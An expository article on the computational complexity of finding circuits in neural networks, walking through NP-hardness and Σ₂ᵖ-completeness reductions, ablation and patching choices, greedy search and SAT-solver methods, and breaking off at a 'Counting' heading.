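# Output-sensitive complexity in mechanistic interpretability

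## Circuits in neural networks and the questions asked about them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of the work looks for circuits, small sets of parts that produce a given behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. Researchers have found circuits by hand and with heuristic programs. Computer scientists have proved that several exact versions of the search are intractable, meaning that no algorithm is likely to solve every case in reasonable time. Output-sensitive complexity is another way to measure the difficulty of such problems. It measures running time against the lengths of both the input and the answer, so a long computation can count as efficient if it produces a long list.

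### Networks, components and circuits

The multilayer perceptron, the simplest network in this literature, consists of layers of neurons, each of which holds one number, its activation. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations using fixed weights, adds a fixed bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The last step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so layer i has activations hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where h₀ is the input. If the network makes a yes-or-no decision, its final neuron instead outputs 1 when its sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

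A neural network can be drawn as a computation graph, with an arrow from each neuron to every neuron that uses its value. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) point out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that the user chooses how finely to divide the graph, so a node can also be a convolutional filter (a pattern detector in an image network) or an attention head (a unit that moves information between words in a language model). A component is any unit that a circuit may keep or drop, such as a node or an arrow between two nodes. A circuit is a subset of the components, so a network with n components has 2ⁿ possible circuits.

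Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and has three hidden neurons:

- a = ReLU(x₁)
- b = ReLU(x₂)
- c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 1 if a + b − c is at least ½, and 0 otherwise. Across the four possible inputs, the network outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0. Suppose a circuit must keep the inputs and the output but may drop any hidden neurons. There are then eight circuits, from the empty one to {a, b, c}.

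### What replaces the dropped components

When a circuit leaves out a component, later neurons still need a value in place of its output. Zero-ablation uses 0. Mean-ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs; *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a separate average for each position in the prompt. Activation patching runs the network on a different input, stores its activations, and copies them into the omitted components while the circuit processes the original input.

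*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. After the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a two-digit number above 17. Researchers collect many such prompts and measure the behaviour as the probability of a later year minus the probability of an earlier one. They also prepare altered prompts whose start year ends in 01, so that almost any ending makes sense. Then they patch activations from the altered prompts into one connection after another and remove the connections where the patch makes little difference. ACDC, the paper's program for automating these removals, kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections on this task, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

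The choice of replacement value can change the result. In the three-neuron network, the output for the input (1, 1) is 1. Under zero-ablation, the empty circuit has a sum of 0 and gives the wrong answer. Mean-ablation replaces a, b and c with their averages over the four inputs, which are ½, ½ and ¼. The same empty circuit then has a sum of ¾ and gives the right answer, even though its output doesn't depend on the input.

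No replacement value is neutral. Zero is arbitrary, and a component may never normally take that value. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports similar objections to averages: they can put a model in a state that no real input produces, and they can erase variation that the behaviour needs. The paper still prefers averages to patching, because patching cannot detect a component whose activation is the same on both prompts of a pair, even if the task depends on it. Conmy and colleagues saw this problem when they tested ACDC on two small transformers compiled from known algorithms, whose correct circuits were therefore known. ACDC did badly on both when it patched in activations from altered inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it used zeros.

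### The faithfulness check

A theorem needs a more precise condition than "makes little difference", so Hadad and colleagues treat faithfulness as a function that takes a circuit and returns True or False. One such function measures the distance between the circuit's outputs and the full network's, using for example the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and returns True when the distance is below a threshold. A circuit that passes this check is a sufficient circuit.

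Everything that follows about hardness concerns some particular check, and there are many. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts six choices in the ablation method alone:

- the granularity of the graph
- the type of component
- the replacement value
- the positions in the prompt
- whether the test destroys the behaviour or restores it
- whether one ablates the circuit or everything outside it

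Two teams that choose differently are searching for different objects, even in the same model and on the same task.

The range of inputs matters at least as much. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call a question local if the circuit must match the network on a finite set of known inputs, and global if it must match on every possible input. In the small example, with zero-ablation, {a} is sufficient locally at (1, 1) but not globally, because on (0, 1) it outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. Only {a, b} and {a, b, c} match the network on all four inputs.

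Hadad and colleagues check circuits over a continuous region around given inputs, which falls between a local check on specific inputs and a global check on all inputs. The region contains infinitely many inputs, but only nearby ones. For four image networks, they first built circuits using an ordinary check on sampled inputs, then tested whether each circuit stayed within tolerance throughout the region. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits did, depending on the network. Passing a local check is therefore weak evidence that a circuit stays within tolerance on nearby inputs, and weaker evidence that it does so on all inputs.

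### One circuit, the smallest circuit, all circuits

People who ask for "the circuit" for a behaviour may want any of three things, which differ greatly in difficulty.

Finding one sufficient circuit is trivial, since the whole network qualifies. The problem becomes interesting only with an added condition, such as a limit on size. A smallest circuit is a sufficient circuit with the fewest components. There can be more than one. At (1, 1), again with zero-ablation, the small network has two, {a} and {b}.

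Listing means producing every circuit of the requested kind. The complete list of sufficient circuits at (1, 1) is {a}, {b}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. The circuit {a, c} is missing because c cancels a, so adding a component can break a working circuit. If every subset of n components qualifies, the list has 2ⁿ entries. Researchers therefore usually ask only for circuits that contain no smaller sufficient circuit, here {a} and {b}, though there can be very many of those too.

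### The complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the input length n. The dividing line is polynomial time, where the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Checking whether a given circuit is locally faithful is in P, because it only requires running the circuit and the network and comparing their outputs.

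NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time. One such problem is deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on input x. The circuit is the proof, but the problem's being in NP does not imply that there is a quick way to find one.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a specified value. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons is also NP-complete. Finding the smallest circuit is at least as hard, because its size determines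 the answer for every u.

A question is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof. An example is "Does this circuit agree with the network on every 0/1 input?" A single input on which they differ proves that the answer is "no", as (0, 1) did for {a}, but a "yes" may have no short proof.

Questions at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy combine the two patterns. A typical one is whether there exists a circuit of at most u neurons that agrees with the network on all inputs. Showing someone the right circuit is no longer enough to prove that it exists, because checking it is itself a coNP question. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this global version is complete for the second level, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class.

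#P, finally, is a class of counting problems. Its members ask how many short proofs a problem in NP has, for example how many sufficient circuits a network has on input x. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since the count shows whether there are any. It is probably much harder: as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, every problem in the whole polynomial hierarchy reduces to counting problems of this kind.

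### How much a hardness proof proves

Every hardness result of this sort depends on P being different from NP, which nobody has proved. In the blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gives the usual reasons for believing that they differ. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed. He finds it more persuasive that such an algorithm would put all of NP in P.

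AI systems settled many open problems in theoretical computer science in autumn 2026, but not P versus NP. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's October release of solutions to 372 open problems brought that question no closer to an answer. Another OpenAI result that month refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm is faster than that but still slower than any polynomial, so NP-hardness should not be taken to mean fully exponential time. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Any gain for circuit search would likewise depend on how it translates into 3-SAT.

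These results are also limited to the worst case. Researchers prove a circuit question NP-hard by showing how to turn any instance of a known hard problem into a network whose circuits encode the solution. An algorithm that worked on every network would have to work on these artificial ones, but trained networks may look nothing like them. Adolfi and colleagues chose worst-case analysis because so little is known about which cases arise in practice. They grant that training might produce networks with structure that makes circuit questions easier, but they interpret the experiments to date as evidence against this.

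### A large search space is not a proof of hardness

Counting the possible circuits in a network does not show that circuit discovery is hard, although this is a common argument. GPT-2 Small has 32,000 connections and therefore 2^32,000 possible circuits, but an algorithm need not check them one by one.

The minimum spanning tree problem shows why. The task is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of a cable between each pair. Twenty towns allow 20¹⁸ different trees, about 2.6 × 10²³, but we can find a cheapest one by going through the 190 possible cables from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one that does not close a loop. We never have to undo a choice because, however the towns are split into two groups, some cheapest network contains a cheapest cable between the groups. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) improves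 on this method with an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

Suppose there are n workers, n jobs and a record of who can do which job. Brute force would examine n! assignments, but Aaronson (2026) notes in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that a standard algorithm finds a complete assignment in polynomial time if one exists. Counting all the complete assignments means computing the permanent of a table of zeros and ones, which is #P-complete. Both problems have the same candidates, so the number of candidates cannot explain the difference in complexity.

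A claim that circuit search is hard needs a proof for a specific request and a specific check. Such proofs exist for finding the smallest circuit. Listing every circuit can also be infeasible whether or not P equals NP, because no algorithm can print all the answers in polynomial time when there are 2ⁿ of them.

If the exact search is intractable, two other ways of measuring running time might help. One compares it with the length of the list of answers, either in total (output-polynomial time) or as the wait between one answer and the next (polynomial delay). The other, fixed-parameter tractability, allows running time to grow very quickly with one small parameter as long as it stays polynomial in everything else.

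The answer is yes only if four conditions hold. The faithfulness check must take little compute, because every method runs it repeatedly. There must be an algorithm whose running time grows with the length of the output list or with the chosen parameter. In trained networks, that list must be short or that parameter small. And researchers must be able to use the resulting circuits.

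## Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

A circuit search can be slow because each check takes a long time, or because there is no good way to choose among the candidates. The central problem in the paper by Adolfi and colleagues, bounded local sufficient circuit, isolates the second difficulty. Given a multilayer perceptron, an input x and a size limit u, the task is to return a circuit of at most u neurons whose output on x equals the network's, or to report that none exists. The circuit must keep the input and output neurons, and any removed neuron outputs zero. Checking a candidate takes only one run on x, so the checks cannot be what makes the problem hard.

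### From cliques to circuits

A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by an edge. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined, so a clique of k vertices contains k(k − 1)/2 edges. CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a graph has a clique of k vertices, is NP-complete.

Adolfi and colleagues turn any such question into a question about circuits. Given a graph and a number k, they build this network:

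- one input neuron, with bias 0, which receives the input 1
- one neuron for each vertex, with bias 0, which reads the input neuron
- one neuron for each edge, with bias −1, which reads the neurons of its two endpoints
- one output neuron, with bias −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1), which reads every edge neuron and outputs 1 if its sum is above zero, and 0 otherwise

All of these connections have weight 1. The budget is k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons.

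With a bias of −1, an edge neuron is 1 if both its endpoints are on and 0 if either is missing. The output neuron's sum rises above zero once k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are active.

The example graph is a triangle with one extra edge attached. Its vertices are A, B, C and D, its edges are AB, AC, BC and CD, and k is 3. The network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons, the output bias is −(3 − 1) = −2, and the budget is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The table gives the activations for the whole network, for the triangle's circuit, and for that circuit with one edge neuron removed.

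| Neuron | Whole network | Triangle's circuit | Triangle's circuit without BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| D | 1 | dropped | dropped |
| AB, AC | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| BC | 1 | 1 | dropped |
| CD | 1 | dropped | dropped |
| Sum at the output neuron | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neurons used | 10 | 8 | 7 |

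Dropping a vertex neuron lowers the sum more. Without A, both AB and AC fall to 0, and the sum is 1 − 2 = −1.

Like the triangle, the edges AC, BC and CD would give three active edge neurons, but they need all four vertex neurons, which makes 9 neurons in total and exceeds the budget. The general proof works the same way.

If the graph has a clique of k vertices, a circuit can keep the neurons for the clique's vertices and edges, along with the input and output neurons. This circuit uses exactly the budget, and its output neuron's sum is 1.

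Suppose that some circuit within the budget outputs 1. It must contain at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge neurons, so the budget allows at most k vertex neurons. Every active edge neuron needs both its endpoints in the circuit, and fewer than k vertices cannot have that many edges between them. So the circuit has exactly k vertex neurons, and their vertices form a clique because every pair is joined by an edge.

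(A graph with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges cannot contain the clique, so one can answer "no" without building anything. If one did build its network, the output would be 0, and an almost empty circuit would match it.)

By comparison, a square has four vertices and four edges but no triangle. For k = 3, it gives another network of 10 neurons with the same biases. Any three edges of a square touch all four vertices, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 9 neurons, one over the budget. On the input 1, the two networks have identical activations in every layer. They differ only in which vertex neurons connect to each edge neuron, and this difference makes the square's smallest circuit 9 neurons instead of 8.

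The network has one neuron per vertex, one per edge and two more, so building it takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for the circuit problem would therefore solve CLIQUE in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The problem is also in NP, because a proposed circuit can be checked in polynomial time, so it is NP-complete.

These hard networks have only two hidden layers, and their weights are all 0 or 1. The hardness depends little on the input. Adolfi and colleagues note that one can disconnect the inputs and set the same activations through biases, so the proof covers continuous inputs as well as binary ones. Requiring the circuit to be subset-minimal doesn't make the problem easier, because no sufficient circuit in these networks is smaller than the budget. Since transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, the result also applies to searches for circuits of individual neurons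 in language models.

A related problem is to find the smallest number of hidden neurons a network needs to reproduce a given target network, without requiring it to be part of an existing network. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that this is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even if they have only one input and one output.

### Ablation, clamping and patching

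A sufficient circuit has to work alone. Researchers often leave the network whole instead and look for a few neurons that change its output when disturbed. Adolfi and colleagues formalise three versions of this, each with known inputs and a budget of k neurons:

- **Ablation:** can removing at most k neurons change the output?
- **Clamping:** can fixing at most k neurons at a given value change the output? (The output neuron itself is off limits.)
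- **Patching:** if one copies at most k activations from a run on another input y, can the network produce its output for y while it processes x?

The local version of each is NP-complete.

The ablation proof adds two neurons that are always on for each vertex neuron of the clique network. They feed the vertex neuron with weights −2 and 1, which keeps it at 0. Ablating the inhibiting neuron, the one with weight −2, turns the vertex neuron on. For the triangle with the extra edge, the new network has 18 neurons and outputs 0. Ablating the inhibiting neurons of A, B and C activates three edge neurons and changes the output to 1, which no other choice of three neurons does.

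Clamping is hard even with one hidden layer. Here the vertex neurons start at 0, and one may fix k neurons at 1. For k of 4 or more, the output changes only if those k neurons are the vertices of a clique. (For k = 3 one could simply clamp three edge neurons.)

The problem remains hard when neurons are patched with real activations instead of the arbitrary zeros of zero-ablation. The proof starts from the dominating set problem, which asks whether a graph has k vertices such that every other vertex shares an edge with at least one of them. The network in the proof has a vertex neuron and a checking neuron for each vertex. A checking neuron is on only if the vertex neurons for its vertex and all that vertex's neighbours are on, and the output is 1 only if every checking neuron is off. The network outputs 0 when all the inputs are 1, and 1 when they are all 0. In the all-ones run, patching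 a vertex neuron with its value from the all-zero run switches off the checking neurons for that vertex and its neighbours, so patching the neurons for a dominating set changes the output from 0 to 1. In the example graph, C is a neighbour of every other vertex, so patching its neuron alone is enough.

### Near-smallest circuits

A researcher might settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest. An additive guarantee means the circuit has at most d more neurons than the minimum, for some fixed d, while a multiplicative guarantee means its size is within a fixed percentage of the minimum. A polynomial-time approximation scheme gives a multiplicative guarantee for any chosen percentage, though its running time may grow steeply as the percentage shrinks.

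Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such scheme exists for the smallest sufficient circuit unless P = NP. This would rule out additive guarantees too. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always came within d neurons of the minimum, for some fixed d. To get within 10%, we could first try every circuit of up to 10d neurons, which takes polynomial time because d is fixed. If none of them worked, we would run the algorithm. The smallest circuit would then have more than 10d neurons, so an excess of d would be less than 10%. The same method works for any percentage.

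The theorem leaves open whether some algorithm could always get within twice the minimum, for example. The theorem also depends on what counts as a circuit. Its proof uses a different network, built from the problem of finding a few vertices that touch every edge. All the vertex neurons in that network output 0 on the given input, but the argument requires each edge's neuron to stay connected to at least one of them. If a circuit can be any subset of neurons with the rest set to zero, one can drop every vertex neuron without changing any other activation, and the argument fails. The CLIQUE proof does not have this problem.

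The result is stronger for ablation, clamping and patching. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a set of neurons whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, even a factor of 1,000. This follows from a theorem about dominating sets, assuming FPT ≠ W[1], a counterpart of P ≠ NP for fixed-parameter algorithms.

Another way to relax the problem is to let the algorithm fail occasionally. Adolfi and colleagues consider algorithms that

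- always run in polynomial time and are wrong on only a small number of inputs
- always run in polynomial time and are right with high probability
- are always right and run in polynomial time with high probability

They conclude that none of these exists for their hard problems, but they only sketch the proof, which relies on an argument from Wareham's *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022) about designing teams of simple robots that move on a grid. That argument assumes P ≠ NP, P = BPP or both, depending on the case. P = BPP means that any yes-or-no problem a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, can also be solved in polynomial time without randomness. If so, such a randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem would make P equal to NP.

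The result about rare errors limits the number of errors, not their share. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so an algorithm that is wrong on only one network in a million still makes exponentially many errors, and the results here do not rule it out.

### Using SAT solvers

Because the local problems are in NP, researchers can translate any of them into a satisfiability problem in polynomial time and run a SAT solver on it. SAT solvers have no good worst-case guarantee, but they are fast on many formulas that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers understand these solvers better than they understand the heuristics used in interpretability.

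The 10-neuron network shows what a translation looks like. Each of the eight hidden neurons gets a variable that is true if the circuit keeps the neuron. Each edge neuron gets a second variable that is true if the neuron is active. The formula then has these conditions:

- an edge neuron can be active only if the circuit keeps it and both its endpoints
- at least three edge neurons are active
- the circuit keeps at most six hidden neurons

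A solver would find the assignment that keeps A, B, C, AB, AC and BC. If the limit is lowered from six to five, no assignment satisfies the formula, so the smallest circuit has 8 neurons, counting the input and output. Lowering the limit until no assignment satisfies the formula finds the smallest circuit in any network, provided the solver finishes.

This approach may not finish. The clique network needs only simple counting, but a trained network has fractional weights, and the formula must describe its additions and multiplications bit by bit. The formula's length is still polynomial in the size of the network, but for a language model it would be enormous. The approach also works only for known inputs, because the global version is probably too hard to translate efficiently into such a formula.

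### Are trained networks easier?

SAT solvers do well because many practical formulas are far from the worst case. The same could be true of trained networks, which may look nothing like the clique networks.

Training a neural network is also hard in the worst case but often feasible in practice. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, all with simple thresholds, can classify a given set of examples correctly. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) stresses that this worst-case theorem does not make every practical training problem hard. Developers routinely train networks with billions of weights.

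The precedent is only partly reassuring, however, because developers use far more neurons than the theorem allows and tolerate some errors, so they don't have to find the smallest possible network or a perfect fit. The equivalent for circuits would be to accept one that isn't the smallest.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* expresses similar optimism about a task other than circuit search, estimating a network's average output from an explanation of its structure. The organisation expects its algorithms to do substantially better on trained networks than its worst-case bounds will guarantee.

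Adolfi and colleagues give redundancy as an example of structure that might make circuits easier to find in trained networks. If many circuits in a network produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them. But those circuits are rival explanations of the behaviour, and finding one gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

Against the optimistic view, Adolfi and colleagues cite experiments showing that circuits found by heuristic search often fail outside the inputs used to find them, contain unnecessary parts, or change with the search settings. Some of this evidence comes from *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which tested six published circuits against criteria for an ideal circuit. Researchers had built two of the circuits into a model by hand and discovered the other four in trained models.

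This evidence is indirect, because when one heuristic finds a disappointing circuit, another fast algorithm might still have succeeded on the same network. The tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* do not search the space of circuits, so they cannot show how hard it is to find a better one. Measuring how the running time of exact methods grows with the size of trained networks would be more informative.

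The theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, any exact algorithm that is fast on trained networks must depend on some property that the clique networks lack. Adolfi and colleagues want researchers to identify such properties so that they can design algorithms with guarantees for networks that have them.

### Why greedy methods still return something useful

ACDC, the program that removes connections one at a time, runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP it cannot always find the smallest circuit. Yet in GPT-2 Small it kept only connections that researchers had already found by hand.

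Adolfi and colleagues explain this by saying that ACDC is well suited to the easier problem of finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit is sufficient and has at least one known component whose removal makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy removal always reaches a quasi-minimal circuit if it starts from a sufficient one and undoes every removal that makes the circuit fail the check.

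The 10-neuron network shows both the value of the method and its weakness. Suppose a greedy program tries to remove D first. The sum at the output neuron falls from 2 to 1, but the output is still 1, so the program leaves D out. It can then remove CD, which is now inactive. No further removal is possible, and the remaining 8 neurons are the triangle's circuit, which is the smallest circuit.

Suppose instead the program starts with AB. The sum again falls to 1, and the program keeps the removal. But every remaining neuron is now essential, so the program stops with 9 neurons. It cannot reach the triangle because it never restores a neuron it has removed.

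The gap can be much wider in a larger network. If a graph consists of a 10-vertex clique and 45 edges that share no endpoints with each other or with the clique, and k is 10, the smallest sufficient circuit has 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 neurons. A program that happens to remove the clique's edge neurons first ends up keeping the 45 separate edges and their 90 endpoints, for a total of 45 + 90 + 2 = 137 neurons.

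Even the larger circuit gives the right output on the input, and it needs every one of its neurons to do so. This helps someone who wants a set of neurons that can produce the behaviour, or who wants to know where the circuit would break. It helps less if someone wants the shortest explanation, because the greedy program's result does not show that a circuit less than half the size exists.

This also helps explain why heuristic results are so uneven. A quasi-minimal circuit can still contain many unnecessary components, since the definition requires only one necessary component. A circuit that matches the network on the tested inputs may fail on others. The result can also depend on an arbitrary choice such as the order of removal, as the two runs on the 10-neuron network show.

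Some language models also have backup components, which become active only when the main ones stop working. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that sequential deletion can miss them. While the main component is in place, removing its backup changes nothing, so a greedy program may discard the backup early. The final circuit can then pass its faithfulness check and still give a misleading picture of what disabling the main component would do in the full model.

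## Circuit questions harder than NP

Checking that a circuit matches the network on every input requires a different method from checking a few known inputs. A network with 50 input neurons has 2⁵⁰ possible 0/1 inputs, about 10¹⁵, which is too many to run. The alternative is to find a counterexample, an input on which the two outputs differ, or prove that none exists.

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier for this, a program that proves a property of a network over a whole region of inputs or finds a counterexample. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then check whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. A verifier can determine this exactly for ReLU networks. In practice, verifiers often save time by computing looser bounds on the outputs, and may then fail to certify a faithful circuit.

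### From tautologies to circuits

The clique network from the local proof also shows that the global question is NP-hard. It has a single input neuron, so the global question adds only the input 0, on which the network and all its circuits output 0. But two inputs are easy to check, so this network cannot show that the global question is harder than the local one. To show that, Adolfi and colleagues use a problem in logic to build a network with many inputs.

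A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of terms, and it is true when at least one term is true. A tautology is a formula that is true for all values of its variables. The input to the minimum DNF tautology problem is a number k and a DNF tautology whose terms each combine up to three conditions, such as "x is true and y is false", written x∧¬y. The problem is to decide whether k or fewer of those terms form a tautology on their own. It is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy (Σ₂ᵖ). Solving it involves choosing the terms and then showing that every assignment of values to the variables makes at least one of them true.

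For a formula with |V| variables and T terms, the network has:

- |V| input neurons, one per variable
- 2|V| variable neurons, two per variable, one of which is 1 when the variable is true and the other when it is false
- T term neurons, each of which is 1 when all the conditions in its term hold
- one gadget neuron, which reads every variable neuron with weight 1 and has bias −(|V| − 1)
- T gate neurons, each of which is 1 only if its term neuron and the gadget neuron are both 1
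- one output neuron, which is 1 if any gate neuron is 1

Since the formula is a tautology, the whole network outputs 1 on every input.

On any input, exactly |V| of the variable neurons are on, so the gadget's sum is |V| − (|V| − 1) = 1. Suppose a circuit drops one variable neuron. On the inputs where that neuron would have been on, the gadget's sum falls to 0, every gate neuron goes to 0, and the circuit outputs 0. A globally sufficient circuit must therefore keep all 2|V| variable neurons, including those that none of its terms use. Without the gadget, a circuit could save neurons by choosing terms that share variables, and its size would no longer reveal how many terms it keeps. (The paper prints the gadget's bias without the minus sign, which would leave the gadget on whatever the circuit dropped.)

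This explains the budget of 3|V| + 2k + 2 neurons. Every sufficient circuit needs the |V| input neurons, the 2|V| variable neurons, the gadget and the output. Each term the circuit keeps adds two more, a term neuron and a gate neuron.

One example is the formula with variables x and y and the four terms x, ¬x, ¬x∧y and ¬x∧¬y. Its network has 16 neurons, and for k = 2 the budget is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12. The table gives the output on each input (x, y).

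| Circuit | Neurons | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Terms x and ¬x | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Terms x and ¬x∧y | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Terms x and ¬x, without the neuron for "y is true" | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the general proof, if k terms form a tautology, the circuit that keeps their neurons and the compulsory ones outputs 1 on every input and uses exactly the budget. Conversely, a globally sufficient circuit within the budget has at most 2k neurons besides the compulsory ones, so it contains at most k complete pairs of a term neuron and its gate. Neither neuron in a pair contributes anything without the other. Since the circuit outputs 1 on every input, the terms in its complete pairs must form a tautology.

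The global question also belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, because it has the form "there is a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs agree". It is therefore complete for that class.

Checking whether a circuit is globally sufficient is hard even when the circuit is given. Suppose a network computes the OR of an arbitrary list of terms plus two added terms, x and ¬x, so that its output is always true. The circuit that drops the two added terms is globally sufficient exactly when the OR of the original list is a tautology, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

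*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) separates the same two difficulties, choosing and checking, in the problem of finding which inputs one can delete from a fixed system without changing its decisions. If every combination of input values can occur, there is only one smallest set of inputs to keep, so there is nothing to choose. Checking whether a single input can be deleted is still coNP-complete when a compact program describes the system. If some combinations never occur, there may be several candidate sets, and choosing one within a size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

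A single SAT solver suits only the local question, but two solvers can alternate to answer the global one. The first finds a circuit within the budget that matches the network on a short list of inputs. The second looks for an input on which that circuit fails and adds it to the list. In the example, if the list starts with every input except (0, 0), the first solver might return the terms x and ¬x∧y. The second would then return (0, 0), after which only the pair x and ¬x would fit. This process always ends, but the list may grow exponentially long first.

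### Necessary circuits

A sufficient circuit can produce a behaviour, but removing it may not stop the behaviour, because another circuit may still produce it. Disabling the behaviour requires removing a necessary circuit, a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit, so that no sufficient circuit remains intact. A necessary circuit also points to steps common to every way of producing the behaviour, though different sufficient circuits may contain different members of it.

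Testing components one at a time can miss such sets. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a model can have several parts where patching any one of them flips a decision, but ablating any single one does not. In its example, each ablation moves the decision score by ½, but flipping the decision takes a change of 1.

Backup attention heads cause a similar problem in GPT-2 Small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) starts with a set of main heads and ranks other heads as possible backups. The circuit's incompleteness score was initially 0.474, and adding the top-ranked heads lowered it by between 0.21 and 0.27. Adding an equal number of random heads gave no such reduction.

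Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small necessary circuit is NP-hard by reduction from hitting set. The goal in hitting set is to choose at most k elements so that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them. Their network has a neuron for each element, which is always on, and a neuron for each set, which is on only if the neurons for all its elements are on. The output is 1 if any set neuron is on.

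Suppose the sets are {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}. To output 1, a circuit must contain at least one set neuron and both its element neurons. Every such circuit therefore contains the neuron for B or the neuron for C, but no single hidden neuron is in all of them. In general, k hidden neurons can hit every sufficient circuit only if k elements can hit every set. The proof works only if the input and output neurons are excluded. The paper's definition allows the output neuron, which belongs to every sufficient circuit, so choosing it alone would make the problem trivial.

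The same reduction shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the smallest necessary circuit, unless P = NP.

Even with one known input, checking a proposed necessary circuit may require a search, because refuting it means finding a sufficient circuit that shares no neurons with it, and there can be exponentially many circuits to consider. The local question is therefore in Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody has shown that it is complete for that class. The hitting-set network can't be used to prove completeness, because the connections between its neurons have no negative weights. Adding neurons to a circuit in that network never turns the output off, so one can check a proposal by removing its neurons and running the rest. A proof of Σ₂ᵖ-completeness would need networks in which adding neurons can make a sufficient circuit insufficient.

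The paper defines the global version in two ways. Under the first definition, the set must intersect every globally sufficient circuit. Under the second, which is stricter, it must intersect every circuit that is sufficient on at least one input. The NP-hardness proof covers both because its network ignores its input. Only the second version is clearly in Σ₂ᵖ. Refuting a proposed set under the first requires finding a circuit that avoids the set and then showing that this circuit is sufficient on all inputs, which adds another quantifier alternation.

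### Robustness

A person who plans to prune a network, or who relies on a behaviour surviving damage, needs to know whether the behaviour survives the loss of any k neurons, and may not need to identify any circuit. Adolfi and colleagues call a network k-robust on an input if removing any k or fewer neurons from a chosen set leaves its output unchanged.

When the chosen set is the whole network, this is the ablation question with "yes" and "no" swapped. The 18-neuron ablation network built from the triangle with an extra edge is 2-robust but not 3-robust, because changing its output takes three removals. A "no" always has a short proof, namely the neurons whose removal changes the output, and the ablation question is NP-complete, so local robustness is coNP-complete. (It is easier if only a few suspect neurons can fail.)

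For the global version, which requires robustness on every input, the paper proves coNP-hardness and membership in Π₂ᵖ, the class of Σ₂ᵖ questions with "yes" and "no" swapped. A simple argument places it lower, in coNP, which makes it coNP-complete. To prove a "no", one only has to name an input and a set of at most k neurons whose removal changes the output on that input, which two runs can check. Requiring robustness on every input does not move the question into a higher class, because the single-input version already covers every set of at most k neurons, and the counterexample only has to specify an input as well.

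### Counting

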